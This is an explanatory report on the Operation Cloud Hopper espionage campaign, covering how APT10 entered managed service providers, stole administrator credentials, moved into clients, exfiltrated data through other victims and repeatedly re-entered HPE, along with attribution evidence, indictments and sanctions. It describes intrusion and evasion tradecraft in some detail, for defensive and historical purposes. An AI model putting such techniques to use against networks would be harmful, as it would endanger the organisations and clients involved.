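# Operation Cloud Hopper and managed service providers as long-term routes into their clients

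## Managed service providers and the group known as APT10

Operation Cloud Hopper was an espionage campaign against companies that run other organisations' computer systems. The intruders broke into those companies and used their access to enter the systems of their customers, whose businesses ranged from banking to mining. Security researchers attribute the campaign to a group they call APT10. The United States and several of its allies say APT10 acted for China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. China denies this. *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), a report by the consulting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, made the campaign public. The two firms had been helping victims since late 2016. US prosecutors charged two Chinese men in December 2018.

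### What a managed service provider does

A managed service provider, or MSP, is a company that runs other organisations' IT systems remotely, usually with administrator rights on them. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), lists servers, storage, networking, consulting and technical support among the services MSPs sell. Using suppliers appeals to businesses because, as BAE Systems' *APT10* (2017) explains, the suppliers take care of background tasks while the business concentrates on its core mission. A supplier here is any outside firm or person that holds an organisation's data or has access to its systems, the organisation is the supplier's client, and an MSP is a supplier with unusually deep access.

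A provider's administrator can install software, create accounts, reset passwords, change security settings and read almost any file. Administrators need those powers for jobs such as patching two thousand machines overnight or restoring a mail server on a Sunday. If the provider had to apply for them each time, the client would lose much of what it was paying for, so the rights tend to stay switched on between jobs. This is standing access, as opposed to access that a client grants for one job and then withdraws. PwC and BAE Systems describe the result as "unfettered and direct access" to clients' networks, and add that providers may also keep large amounts of client data on their own machines.

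A provider's employees log in to a client's systems with credentials, such as passwords, keys, tokens or certificates, that identify them to the system. The system checks only the credential, so a thief who has an administrator's password can do most of what the administrator can. The employees often connect through a jump server, a computer that sits between the provider's network and the client's. This lets the client accept connections from one known machine and refuse all others, but it also gives that machine a path to every client it serves. *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers*, a Reuters article (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), reports that jump servers were what APT10 most wanted to find once it was inside a provider.

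A foothold is a compromised account or machine that lets an intruder come back. Lateral movement is going on from there to other computers, within one network or across linked ones, and exfiltration is copying stolen data out of the victim's network. Dwell time is the time between the intruder's entry and its discovery. Cloud Hopper was unusual because the lateral movement crossed from one company into another.

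Dwell time matters especially to companies that train large AI models. Their most valuable possession is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. These companies take on suppliers long before their weights are worth stealing, and an intruder who enters early through a supplier may still have access when the weights become valuable. Chinese state-backed groups have allegedly begun to target AI companies (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*).

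The word "cloud" in the campaign's name has caused some confusion. Newspapers often called the compromised firms cloud providers, and the Wall Street Journal's investigation, which also appeared as Fox Business' *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*, uses "cloud providers" and "managed service providers" interchangeably. The categories overlap, since some of the firms also sold cloud hosting. But a company that only rents computers in a cloud normally administers its own systems on them and keeps the administrator passwords to itself, whereas a company that hires an MSP gives it administrative control. Cloud Hopper targeted firms that managed their clients' IT, and the intruders used that management access to reach the clients.

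### APT10 and its turn to providers

"APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a group that picks its targets, breaks in with sophisticated techniques and stays inside. The American security company FireEye coined the name APT10. PwC calls the group Red Apollo, BAE Systems calls it CVNX and CrowdStrike calls it Stone Panda. Other names include menuPass and Potassium. The group has several names because outsiders have no list of its members, so each firm labels the cluster of intrusions it can see that share tools and internet addresses.

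APT10 may be more than one team. PwC and BAE Systems thought it consisted of several, with separate staff for registering domains, managing infrastructure, writing malware, running the intrusions and analysing the results. Western officials told Stubbs and colleagues that more than one Chinese government-backed group took part in the wider campaign, and that APT10 was the most feared of them.

Accounts of when the group began also differ. The earliest activity known to PwC and BAE Systems dates from December 2009, while the US Department of Justice says the group began in about 2006. According to the indictment, InfraGard, a partnership between US businesses and the FBI, published a list of malicious domains in February 2007 that prosecutors say belonged to APT10. If the indictment describes the list correctly, it gives some support to the earlier date.

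In its first years, the group attacked its targets directly. Prosecutors call this phase the Technology Theft Campaign and say the group broke into more than 45 companies and US government agencies, including makers of aircraft, satellite and maritime technology, two NASA centres and a Department of Energy national laboratory. It usually got in by spear phishing, which means sending a chosen person an email written to make them open an infected file or give up a password. In one case, employees of a helicopter manufacturer received an email that appeared to come from a communications technology company, with the subject line "C17 Antenna problems" and a Word document that looked like a test report. Opening the document installed malware. According to the indictment, the sender had logged in from a computer in Tianjin, China.

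Direct attacks work, but each new target needs its own research and lure. One successful intrusion into a managed service provider can open the way to all the organisations it serves, potentially thousands by PwC and BAE Systems' estimate. The director of the FBI likened this to stealing the master keys to an apartment complex, according to the Wall Street Journal's account on Fox Business. Attackers had gone through suppliers before APT10 did. PwC and BAE Systems cite the 2013 theft from the American retailer Target, in which the thieves got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. APT10 also continued its direct attacks during Cloud Hopper, sending emails to Japanese organisations in the name of bodies such as Japan's foreign ministry.

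US prosecutors date the group's turn to MSPs to "at least in or about 2014". PwC and BAE Systems consider it almost certain (more than 90 per cent on their report's scale) that the group was targeting several providers from 2016, but only likely (51 to 75 per cent) that it had begun by 2014. The Journal's sources describe a mining company that the hackers reached through its provider in 2013, as a kind of test case. The year 2014 is a reasonable working date, but it marks the earliest activity prosecutors were ready to allege, and the group may have started earlier.

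### How the campaign came to light

- Early 2016: Kris McConkey, an investigator at PwC in London, and his team notice the intrusion during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. They take it for a one-off, because the attackers have come in through the firm's provider, and then find the same pattern at other clients.
- April 2017: PwC and BAE Systems publish their report. Later in the month the US Department of Homeland Security issues a public alert about intrusions of this kind.
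- October 2018: The department issues a further alert, this time specifically about attackers who exploit managed service providers.
- 20 December 2018: Prosecutors in New York unseal the indictment, which they had filed three days earlier. Britain, Australia and other allies issue statements in support.
- June 2019: Reuters publishes its investigation, which names providers and clients that the indictment had left anonymous.
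- December 2019: The Wall Street Journal reports that the campaign was much larger than the indictment suggested.
- 30 July 2020: The European Union imposes sanctions on two men and a company over Cloud Hopper.

These are dates of outside discovery and publication. Some of the providers knew of intruders in their own networks well before 2016.

### The evidence for attribution

Much of the public technical evidence concerns the hours at which APT10 worked. PwC and BAE Systems plotted when the group registered its internet domains, when its programmers compiled their malware (the step that turns source code into a working program and usually stamps the file with a time) and when its operators were active in victims' networks. The operators were active mainly between midnight and 10:00 UTC, which is 08:00 to 18:00 in China (UTC+8) and fits an office day there. The domain registrations also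 show a two-hour gap at midday, China time. PwC and BAE Systems note that US prosecutors had earlier found the same pattern, including a long lunch break, in another Chinese group, APT1.

The UTC+8 working pattern would also fit Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia. A programmer can falsify a compile time by changing a computer's clock, though live activity is harder to fake because somebody has to be at the keyboard. ChChes, the malware that APT10 used against Japanese targets, has compile times that do not match Chinese office hours. PwC and BAE Systems suggest that the group was trying to confuse investigators, or that the tool started as a developer's side project. Either could be true, but if deception can explain a mismatch, then a match is somewhat weaker evidence than it seemed.

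The reuse of infrastructure is stronger evidence, though for a narrower claim. It links Cloud Hopper to a group with a history, but doesn't show where its members were based or who employed them. APT10's malware contained domain names that it contacted for instructions. The group mostly used dynamic DNS services, which let a customer point a name at a different computer at any moment, so blocking one computer achieved little. But if two names have pointed to the same machine, the same party probably controlled both. By following such overlaps, PwC and BAE Systems connected the domains from 2016 to older ones that FireEye had published in 2014, and judged it highly likely that a single party was responsible for all of them. Prosecutors say APT10 registered about 1,300 malicious domains for the MSP campaign, some of them through accounts opened as early as 2010.

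PwC and BAE Systems also cite the choice of victims, which broadly matched the priorities of China's 2016 Five-Year Plan and of Made in China 2025, a government programme for ten favoured industries. This is their weakest argument, because the ten industries range from farm machinery through aerospace to medicine, and it would be hard to find a group of large industrial companies outside them.

PwC and BAE Systems rated it "highly likely", or 76 to 90 per cent on their scale, that APT10 was based in China, but they did not name a Chinese agency. The public case that the group worked for the Chinese state depends on governments, chiefly on the US indictment. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, worked for a Tianjin company called Huaying Haitai Science and Technology Development Company and "acted in association with" the Tianjin State Security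 Bureau, a branch of the Ministry of State Security. Zhu, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses, normally with the owner's consent), allegedly carried out intrusions and recruited others. Zhang allegedly wrote and tested malware, and both men allegedly registered domains. One of Zhu's online aliases was "CVNX", which is also BAE Systems' name for the group. The indictment also describes people who worked in an office and did most of their hacking during Chinese working hours, which is consistent with the evidence from the timing of the group's activity.

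The indictment says little about the bureau, stating the association without explaining how investigators established it. The government may well have based the claim on intelligence it preferred to keep secret, but outside readers cannot check that intelligence, so the public evidence for the link to the ministry is weaker than the public evidence linking the various intrusions to each other.

### Charges, denial and sanctions

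Zhu and Zhang each face one count of conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one of aggravated identity theft, which together carry up to 27 years in prison. No court has tested the charges, and the defendants are presumed innocent. *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the announcement of the case by the US Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, states that every fact in the indictment should be treated as an allegation.

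China's foreign ministry told Stubbs and colleagues that the government had "never in any form participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets, and called the charges "warrantless accusations". The US Justice Department called such denials "ritualistic and bogus". Britain, Australia and New Zealand sided with Washington and formally described APT10 as acting on behalf of the Chinese government, as De Tomas Colatin records in *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*. How far those three governments relied on their own evidence is not public.

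In the European Union, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) instead imposed sanctions on Zhang, Huaying Haitai and a third man, Gao Qiang, on the grounds that Huaying Haitai had supported Cloud Hopper and employed both men, and that Gao had ties to the computers from which APT10 controlled its malware. The EU list includes Gao, who is not a defendant in the US case, but omits Zhu, who is. The measures, the EU's first sanctions for cyber-attacks, are a travel ban, an asset freeze and a ban on providing the listed parties with funds. They do not amount to a European finding against Beijing. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, distinguishes such sanctions from attributing responsibility to a state, and the reasons given for the three listings do not mention the Ministry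 of State Security.

The EU renewed the listings on 11 May 2026, extending them until 18 May 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2019/797 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) also revised their wording. The listings now link Gao and Zhang to an APT10 "umbrella" and call Huaying Haitai a company that APT10 used. This fits the view of APT10 as several teams better than the 2020 wording, which described a single "actor".

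Zhu and Zhang are probably still at large, although the last firm report of this is the Journal's article on Fox Business from December 2019. The EU's 2026 text lists a street address for Zhang in Tianjin, but it is the same address as in 2020 and the Council may have copied it. Stubbs and colleagues thought extradition unlikely, and it remains so while the men stay in China, but they could be arrested if they travel abroad. Xu Zewei, whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking for the same ministry in a separate campaign known as Hafnium, went on holiday to Milan in July 2025. Italian police arrested him there, and by April 2026 he was in American custody, according to Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*.

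## How the attackers moved from a provider to its clients

APT10 broke into a provider, stole an administrator's credentials, used them to enter the clients it wanted, and then took data out, often through another company's computers. PwC and BAE Systems describe this whole sequence, but in general terms and across many victims. US prosecutors summarise it as allegations. The Australian government published the most detailed public account of an intrusion into a single client, but it begins only when the intruder arrives from the provider. The full sequence therefore combines several accounts, and some intrusions probably skipped steps or took them in a different order.

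### Getting into the provider

The attackers often spear-phished the provider's staff, according to Stubbs and colleagues, and one employee's mistake could let them in. Some of the emails went to administrators with high-level access, according to the Wall Street Journal's account on Fox Business. In other cases the attackers came in through the systems of the provider's contractors. Even a client that had vetted its provider carefully might not have known who those contractors were.

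APT10 disguised the signs that a defender at the provider could have noticed: an odd email, a new program on somebody's computer, or that computer's repeated connections to an unfamiliar internet address. PwC and BAE Systems found that the group researched its targets and matched its bait documents to the recipient's interests. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the malware posed as operating system files. CISA's *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors* (2017), an alert from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, adds that many of the group's domains imitated Windows update sites, so an infected machine could seem to be fetching updates. Some of the malware ran only in memory and left nothing on the disk to examine.

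The client could see none of this, because it all happened on another company's network.

### Stealing an administrator's credentials

Malware on one employee's computer gives an attacker little access beyond that computer. To reach other machines, APT10 needed their administrators' credentials. It usually got them by running password-stealing tools against a domain controller, the server that stores a Windows network's accounts and checks their passwords. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American technology company, ran one of the largest providers breached in the campaign. Stubbs and colleagues report that intruders there repeatedly stole whole directories of credentials, enough to impersonate hundreds of employees.

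Defenders probably had their best chance to catch the intruders when they stole passwords. Security teams know the common password-stealing tools, and hardly anyone has an everyday reason to copy an account database. APT10 reduced the risk of being caught by getting legitimate, signed software to load its tools. PwC and BAE Systems saw it use Windows Defender, Microsoft's security program, in this way.

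Once the attackers had the credentials, they relied much less on malware. CISA considered impersonating users the group's main technique and malware a secondary one, used to keep a way back in. The FBI's 2019 notice to companies, *Chinese APT10 intrusion activities target Government, Cloud-Computing Managed Service Providers*, describes a group that looks for providers' administrator credentials after its first break-in and uses them to move between provider and client. In most of the cases PwC and BAE Systems examined, the stolen credentials carried administrator rights, sometimes over a whole Windows domain (a group of machines and accounts managed together).

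### Finding the way across

To reach clients with an administrator's password, the attackers had to know which machines led to them. They mapped the provider's network, mostly with tools that come with Windows, and looked for jump servers and machines that accepted the same credentials from both the provider and the client. For example, if a provider places a monitoring server inside a client's network and the staff of both companies log in to it, an attacker who controls that server may be able to collect passwords from either company and move between their networks in either direction.

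CISA warned in *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers* (2018) that attackers with a provider's credentials could move from the provider to a client and back again. A client's security therefore depends partly on the provider's other clients, with which it has no dealings. At HPE, many of the compromised machines served several customers at once, according to the documents Stubbs and colleagues saw.

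The mapping left traces, but they looked like ordinary administration. According to CISA, defenders often cannot block the built-in tools because administrators need them, and the tools' legitimate use makes anomalies hard to spot even in complete logs. Some of the attackers' habits were more distinctive. They would connect to several machines within seconds and stay on each for as little as five seconds, which an automated inventory program might do but a person doing repairs probably would not. One operator spent more than an hour trying to get malware to call out from a machine that had no internet connection, then gave up and deleted the malware. An administrator who knew the network would not have tried this. But someone had to be watching that machine to notice, and PwC and BAE Systems found that the group liked to put malware on minor support systems as well as important ones, because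 administrators pay less attention to the minor ones.

### Choosing clients

Once inside a provider, the attackers could choose which of its clients to enter. PwC and BAE Systems say the attackers entered those that fitted APT10's "targeting profile". The Journal identified hundreds of firms that had relationships with breached providers, while prosecutors listed 14 victim companies and described that as a minimum. Much of the gap may reflect what prosecutors could prove, and the Journal counted firms that were exposed, whether or not the attackers had entered them. Still, the attackers had access to more companies than they could have searched properly, so they must have chosen among them.

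For this step, the attackers needed only the customer information that a provider keeps for its own use. The provider might have noticed someone reading customer records without a matching support request, but the client could see nothing until the attackers logged in to its systems.

Once inside a client, some intruders searched for documents containing particular strings of characters. One of Stubbs and colleagues' sources likened others to "drunken burglars" who got lost and seemed to grab files at random. People familiar with the operation attributed the difference to the number of teams involved.

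### The record from one client

In March 2017 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) learned of malware on a computer at the Australian arm of a multinational construction services company. Its findings appear in ACSC's *Compromise of an Australian Company via their Managed Service Provider* (2023), which it first released in December 2018, the day after the US indictment became public. The main events were these:

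- 19 September 2016: Someone logs in to one of the company's domain controllers with a support account that the company had legitimately given its provider. The connection comes from an internet address belonging to the provider. Twenty-five seconds later the intruder installs malware under a name that suggests an office program.
- October to early November 2016: The intruder installs the malware on four workstations.
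- 8 November 2016: The intruder saves lists of users, groups and computers. They contain no passwords but amount to a map of the company's global network.
- 25 November 2016: The intruder copies the account database of a second domain controller, including encrypted passwords that ACSC believes an attacker could easily decrypt.
- 9 to 12 May 2017: Working from one of the workstations, the intruder puts suspicious software on two domain controllers in another country and connects to 12 other machines, some of them outside Australia.
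- 22 May 2017: The intruder deletes evidence from that workstation.

The first login did not look suspicious on its own. It used a real account, came from the provider's address and reached a domain controller, one of the machines that support staff work on. To notice a problem, a defender had to compare the records of the login and the new program that appeared 25 seconds later, then check whether the provider had an open job that called for the program. Even then, the program could still have looked routine, because providers install software all the time.

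The defender also needed records that went back far enough. By default, Windows machines typically keep their own logs for about three days, according to CISA's October 2018 alert, and the company's first known warning came about six months after the login. ACSC could reconstruct the login because some trace had survived, and it advised the company to keep logs for at least 18 months. The login of 19 September is the earliest evidence ACSC found, so the intruder may have entered before then.

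By late November the intruder probably no longer needed the provider. ACSC notes that an attacker with the company's own passwords could log in remotely as an employee would. If the company had cut off its provider in December, it would have closed the original route but left the intruder with others. PwC and BAE Systems found that APT10 tended to keep using the provider's credentials even after entering a client, presumably because they still worked and drew little attention.

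The Australian record doesn't explain how the attackers obtained the support account. ACSC (2018) describes a theft of commercial secrets when introducing the findings, but the dated events cover only the copying of account and network data.

### Taking the data out through someone else

The attackers now had to move large files out of a network whose owner might be watching its internet connections. They first packed the files into compressed archives, which prosecutors say they encrypted, and often left the archives in a computer's recycle bin until they were ready to move them. A defender could have noticed large new files there. Encryption hides the contents from filters that scan outgoing files for confidential material.

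PwC and BAE Systems describe the data theft as a "push" followed by a "pull". The attackers pushed an archive from the client to another network they controlled, either the provider's or another victim's, and later pulled it from there to their own servers. They copied the files with tools that administrators also use.

Suppose the attackers move an archive from client A to the provider, then to client B, and then to a server they have rented. Client A's defenders see a transfer to the company that runs their computers, which is a normal destination for backups and diagnostic files. FactorDaily's *China-based hacker group APT10 now targeting firms in India* (2017) reported that FireEye thought a client's defenders were likely to view such traffic as benign. The provider sees data moving between two of its customers' systems, which is more unusual, but the provider may have no rule against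 it. Only client B has a connection to an unfamiliar server, and the data leaving through it came from client A.

One firm later discovered that its network held data stolen from at least five other companies, according to the Journal's account on Fox Business. The attackers had been using the network as a drop box. This made investigations harder, because anyone who traced a client's files to such a firm would have needed cooperation and logs from a second victim to follow them further. A company with nothing worth stealing could also still be useful to APT10.

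PwC and BAE Systems saw the attackers sometimes skip the detour and send archives straight from a victim to outside addresses. In 2015 investigators found at least four HP machines, all dedicated to the travel-booking company Sabre, sending large amounts of data to an external server. Sabre told Stubbs and colleagues that its investigation had found no loss of traveller data. Large transfers like these can show up as unusual changes in bandwidth. CISA's 2017 alert advised providers to look for such changes at the finest level they could measure, because a transfer that stands out on one machine can go unnoticed in the traffic of a whole data centre. Backups also produce sudden large transfers, so a jump in volume is a reason to check the destination but proves little by itself.

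### Four properties of the access

Four properties of a provider's access made this route worth the effort for the attackers. An outside firm can have any of them without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

The attackers had standing access to clients. In the Australian case, the support account worked whenever the intruder wanted to use it, and nobody at the client had to approve a visit. Investigators at PwC noticed what they called a "Tuesday team", which checked that the stolen usernames and passwords still worked. Another group often came in a few days later to collect data. That division of labour only makes sense if stolen credentials usually keep working for several days. In an October 2018 alert, CISA suggested that clients keep a provider's accounts disabled until there is work to do, and set them to expire with the contract. Most clients probably weren't doing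 this already, since CISA would then have had little reason to suggest it.

Providers' accounts were also privileged, since they usually carried administrator rights. Privilege is separate from how long access lasts. An auditor who receives full rights over a system for a fortnight has privileged access that isn't standing, while a contractor with a permanent login to one shared folder has standing access that isn't privileged.

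One break-in became many because providers used the same machines, and sometimes the same credentials, to serve several clients. This made a large provider what BAE Systems calls a "hub". Providers share systems mainly because of cost. CISA's 2017 alert attributes the sharing to operational efficiency, and in BAE Systems (2017) Adrian Nish, who led the company's cyber threat intelligence, urged clients to make sure they were not squeezing their suppliers' prices at the expense of security.

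The intruders' activity was hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Orin Paliwoda, an FBI agent on the case, said they "basically look like any other traffic". Their hours did not necessarily give them away either. APT10's working day in China covered the evening and night in New York, but providers often do maintenance overnight, and a provider with engineers in India would have had people at work for much of the same period. Lists of known malicious files and addresses would not flag a valid login from the provider's own address. In its guidance for providers, ACSC (2018) warned that the absence of such files or addresses is not evidence that no intrusion took place.

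This difficulty is the least absolute of the four. The Australian login looked suspicious only alongside what followed, so how hard it was to detect depended on how much the defender recorded and how well they knew the provider's schedule. A client that could match every login to a support request would have had a much better chance of detecting it.

### How sharing changes the damage: an invented example

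Imagine a provider with 40 clients. For 12 of them its engineers use one shared administrator credential, because the 12 signed up in the same year and a single password was convenient. Each of the other 28 has its own. All the engineers' connections pass through one jump server. How many clients an intruder can reach depends on what the intruder steals:

| What the intruder has | Clients within reach | Share of the 40 |
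|---|---|---|
| A credential limited to one client | 1 | 2.5% |
| The shared credential | 12 | 30% |
| Control of the jump server | Up to 40 | Up to 100% |

The first two rows apply only if the intruder can also get a connection to the client, for example from a compromised machine at the provider. The figure in the last row is a maximum because control of the jump server provides the connections but not necessarily the passwords. The provider has 29 credentials, 28 individual ones and the shared one. An intruder who stole them one at a time would need 29 successful thefts to reach every client. On the jump server, the intruder can wait for engineers to log in and may be able to capture each credential as they use it. If the engineers work on every client at least once a month, a month of undetected control could be enough to reach all 40.

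An intruder might also steal the shared credential from any of the 12 client networks where engineers use it. Poor security at one of these clients therefore puts the other 11 at risk, even if they have never heard of that company. The 28 clients with their own credentials don't have this problem, though the jump server still connects them to all the other clients.

In the 2017 alert, CISA observed that many providers use this arrangement, supporting multiple clients from common core infrastructure that "should be logically isolated". Logical isolation means clients may share physical equipment, but software keeps them apart, so access to one client's part gives no access to another's. If the invented provider issued 40 separate credentials and replaced the common jump server with an isolated gateway for each client, an attacker who stole one credential or captured one gateway could reach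 only one client. A specialist quoted in Dark Reading's *China-Based Threat Actor APT10 Ramps Up Cyber Espionage Activity* proposed the same standard, that a single breach should affect "a maximum of one customer".

That standard is harder to meet than it looks in the example. An engineer who looks after ten clients may log in to ten isolated gateways from the same laptop, and an intruder who controls the laptop could reach all ten. A central program that installs updates for every client creates the same risk on a larger scale. To limit the damage to one client, the provider would also have to separate its engineers' computers and its management tools, and would lose some of the savings that made sharing attractive.

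## How the attackers stayed for years and came back after removal

To remove an intruder for good, a company has to close every way back in. If it misses one infected machine or leaves one stolen password unchanged, the intruder can use that to regain the rest of its access. APT10 kept several kinds of access at once, so it could lose one without losing the network. At Hewlett Packard, the provider with the best-documented case, security staff spent at least five years expelling intruders who came back.

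### Several ways back in

PwC and BAE Systems found APT10's malware on minor support systems as well as important servers. Defenders tend to start a clean-up with the important servers. If they stop there, the group could wait on an overlooked support machine until the clean-up is over and then attack the servers again.

APT10 used different malware for getting in and for staying. To get in, it used small, disposable programs, which PwC and BAE Systems call "tactical". ChChes, for example, did little more than send the attackers a description of the infected machine and any passwords saved in its browser, so the group lost almost nothing if a defender found a copy. On machines worth keeping, the attackers installed "sustained" malware with full remote control. PwC and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper Technical Annex* (2017) gives its purpose as keeping access "even if stolen credentials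 are changed". Stolen passwords, in turn, still worked after a defender deleted the malware. To shut the attackers out, the defender had to remove the malware and change the passwords at about the same time.

PlugX, the group's main sustained malware from 2014 to 2016, installed itself as a Windows service (a program that runs in the background and starts with the computer), so restarting the machine did not remove it. The service regularly checked that PlugX was still running. Its configuration file listed four servers it could contact for instructions, so blocking one left three others. In early 2017, PwC and BAE Systems found a newer setup that used Quasar, a freely available remote-control program. A small loader searched a Windows folder for an encrypted file, decoded it and ran the result. The loader was almost a month older than the program it loaded, so the operators could apparently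 replace the main program without changing the loader.

The attackers also had to maintain their access, because employees change passwords and companies replace machines. The "Tuesday team" probably served this purpose. By testing stolen passwords regularly, it could learn that one had stopped working while others still worked, and the attackers could steal a replacement before they needed it. Whole directories of credentials, like those the intruders took from HPE, gave them many more passwords to fall back on. Resetting the passwords of 20 suspicious accounts does little against a thief who holds hundreds. The company has to reset all of them, and an intruder who still has a foothold on a domain controller can copy the new ones.

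At the Australian construction company, the intruder maintained its access after the first break-in. It reinstalled or updated PlugX on the same server that autumn, and on 23 December 2016 installed it again on a workstation under the name "SAP Quick Installer". On 4 January 2017 the intruder "parked" some of its infrastructure, as ACSC puts it, by pointing the malware's domain at addresses that lead nowhere, such as 0.0.0.0. The malware was still on the machines but had no server to reach, so anyone checking the network for connections to suspicious computers would have found little.

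The next event ACSC records came 111 days later. On 25 April the intruder replaced PlugX on the workstation with a newer program, RedLeaves. The intruder made a new listing of the company's network on 3 May and ran a password-stealing tool on 8 May. ACSC was first warned of the infection in March, so the intruder was still renewing its access a month or two after somebody had noticed the infection. The investigators may have left the intruder alone for a time to learn more, as is common, but this isn't clear from the published account.

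### New tools after each exposure

Publishing APT10's malware and domains helped defenders only until the group switched to new ones. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group made such changes throughout the conspiracy. After InfraGard's list of malicious domains came out in February 2007, the group stopped using the domains on it. After a security firm's report in April 2017, it began using new domains and new variants of its malware.

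APT10 made a similar change after FireEye's 2013 report on Poison Ivy, then the group's main tool for long stays. PwC and BAE Systems write that APT10 stopped using Poison Ivy after that report and moved to PlugX. But their technical annex analyses an APT10 copy of Poison Ivy compiled in mid-2014, so the group probably switched more gradually than they describe.

It is harder to show that exposure caused every change of tools. PwC and BAE Systems saw the group testing Quasar and introducing ChChes and RedLeaves in late 2016, months before their report appeared. They think frequent publications linking PlugX to Chinese groups had made it too easy to recognise, but also note that attackers review their tools from time to time anyway. The cause is also uncertain in the Australian network, where RedLeaves arrived three weeks after Cloud Hopper became public. ACSC suggests that this may have been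 a reaction to the publicity, but researchers had already described RedLeaves in February, so the operator could have been carrying out an upgrade the group had planned earlier.

An intruder who still has access can change tools and domains without breaking in again, whatever the reason for the change. A list of bad files and domains is therefore most useful in the days after publication, before the group replaces them. A company that searches a month later may find nothing and wrongly conclude that it is clean. If it has kept old network traffic records, it can still check them for connections to the published domains.

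### Hewlett Packard

Hewlett Packard's IT services business became part of HPE and then passed to a new company, DXC Technology, in 2017. Most of the known history of the intrusions comes from Stubbs and colleagues, who drew on internal documents and ten people with knowledge of the matter. *Ghosts in the Clouds* (Barry and Volz, 2019), the full version of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, adds the date for APT10, and an earlier Reuters article (2018) adds the investigation of early 2017.

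- January 2010: The earliest infections that investigators later find date from this month or before it.
- 2012: Hewlett Packard finds malicious code on one of its servers and calls in outside experts, who trace the infections back to 2010.
- After the discovery: Security staff track the intruders, strengthen the company's defences and try to close all known footholds at the same moment. The intruders return. This cycle continues for at least five years.
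- Early 2014: APT10 is a serious problem at the company by this time, and may have been one earlier.
- 2015: The FBI tells the company about infected computers that are communicating with an outside server. HPE combines three existing investigations into one, called Tripleplay.
- Late 2016: A presentation to executives puts the number of compromised systems at up to 122 managed by HPE and 102 more that are due to pass to DXC.
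- Early 2017: HPE conducts a large breach investigation.
- Mid-2017: An internal chart lists investigations that the staff have codenamed by customer.

The plan to close all known footholds at once was sound, because an intruder who notices defenders cleaning one machine at a time moves to others. But the plan covered only the footholds staff knew about, and there are signs that the intruders knew about the plan. According to Stubbs and colleagues, the intruders would take large amounts of data shortly before an expulsion was due.

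Barry and Volz offer a possible explanation. Several people familiar with the matter told them that the hackers had gained access to HPE's incident response team, which was supposed to remove them. One of these people said the hackers watched the clean-up and re-entered systems once the team had finished. An intruder who can read the team's messages learns when the next expulsion is planned and, more usefully, which footholds the team has found and which are still safe to keep.

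These accounts are anonymous, and only one person described the attackers returning to cleaned systems. The accounts are consistent with the thefts before planned expulsions, which Reuters reported separately. HPE's spokesman, Adam Bauer, told Barry and Volz that the company had worked "until we were confident the intruders were eliminated from the systems in question". Even if that is true, intruders could have remained on other systems or returned later. HPE also told Stubbs and colleagues that it had worked diligently for its customers to mitigate the attack. No technical report on the case is public, so outsiders cannot check the anonymous accounts or HPE's statements in detail.

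HPE's difficulties also made clients' own clean-ups less effective. Hackers broke into Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, five times between 2014 and 2017. Its security staff beat back a wave of attacks in 2015, but in September 2016, at the start of a response they named Pinot Noir, they found the intruders in the network again and could see that the connection came through HPE. Ericsson could not close that route by cleaning its own machines, because it did not control HPE's. Some of the malware on Ericsson's servers carried digital certificates stolen from large technology companies, which made it look like legitimate software, and the intruders had altered logs and deleted files. Barry and Volz report that HPE failed to see hackers re-enter clients' networks while it was telling customers that they were in the clear.

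### One long stay or several

APT10 may not have been responsible for all seven years of this history. Other Chinese groups took part in the wider campaign, and the earliest date reported for APT10 at the company is early 2014. No public evidence links APT10 to the infections of January 2010. They may have been the work of another group, or an early APT10 operation, since prosecutors date the group to 2006.

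The length of each stay is also uncertain. A source told Reuters that the hackers had breached HPE and IBM, another large provider, multiple times, and that the breaches lasted "weeks and months". This and the five-year figure can both be true, because the cycle of expulsion and return went on for years, but any one breach might have lasted a few months before HPE's staff found it.

An intruder can come back after a failed removal, using malware the defenders missed or a password they didn't change, or can break in again by sending staff new infected emails. Most public accounts give no detail beyond saying that the hackers "returned". They reportedly watched HPE's response team, which suggests that removals there failed, and it would be surprising if the hackers had needed a completely new break-in every time.

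### What passed to DXC

On 3 April 2017 HPE split off its services business and merged it with another provider, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), to form DXC. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Completes Spin-off and Merger of its Enterprise Services Business* (2017) put the expected value of the deal to HPE and its shareholders at about $13.5 billion after tax. PwC and BAE Systems published their report on Cloud Hopper in the same week.

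When a business moves to a new company, its machines, user accounts and client connections usually go with it, along with any foothold attackers have in them. Several months before the deal closed, HPE's executives knew of 102 compromised systems in the part they were about to spin off. The number of these that were clean by 3 April is not public. Stubbs and colleagues list both CSC and DXC among the firms that Cloud Hopper compromised, so DXC may have inherited intrusions from both HPE and CSC.

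The companies' systems may also have stayed connected after the legal separation. DXC Technology's *Form 8-K* (2017), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists a transition services agreement among the contracts that accompanied the split. Under such an agreement, the companies usually keep supplying each other with services, often including IT, until each can manage alone. If these companies shared IT services, an intruder in one could still have had a path to the other after the split.

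A careful check before the merger probably would not have caught all this. Hewlett Packard's own security staff knew the network and had been hunting the intruders since 2012, but they had repeatedly failed to find every foothold. A merger partner's auditors would have had only weeks and less access. They could, however, have asked for the list of known compromises and insisted on rebuilding those machines before connecting them to anything else.

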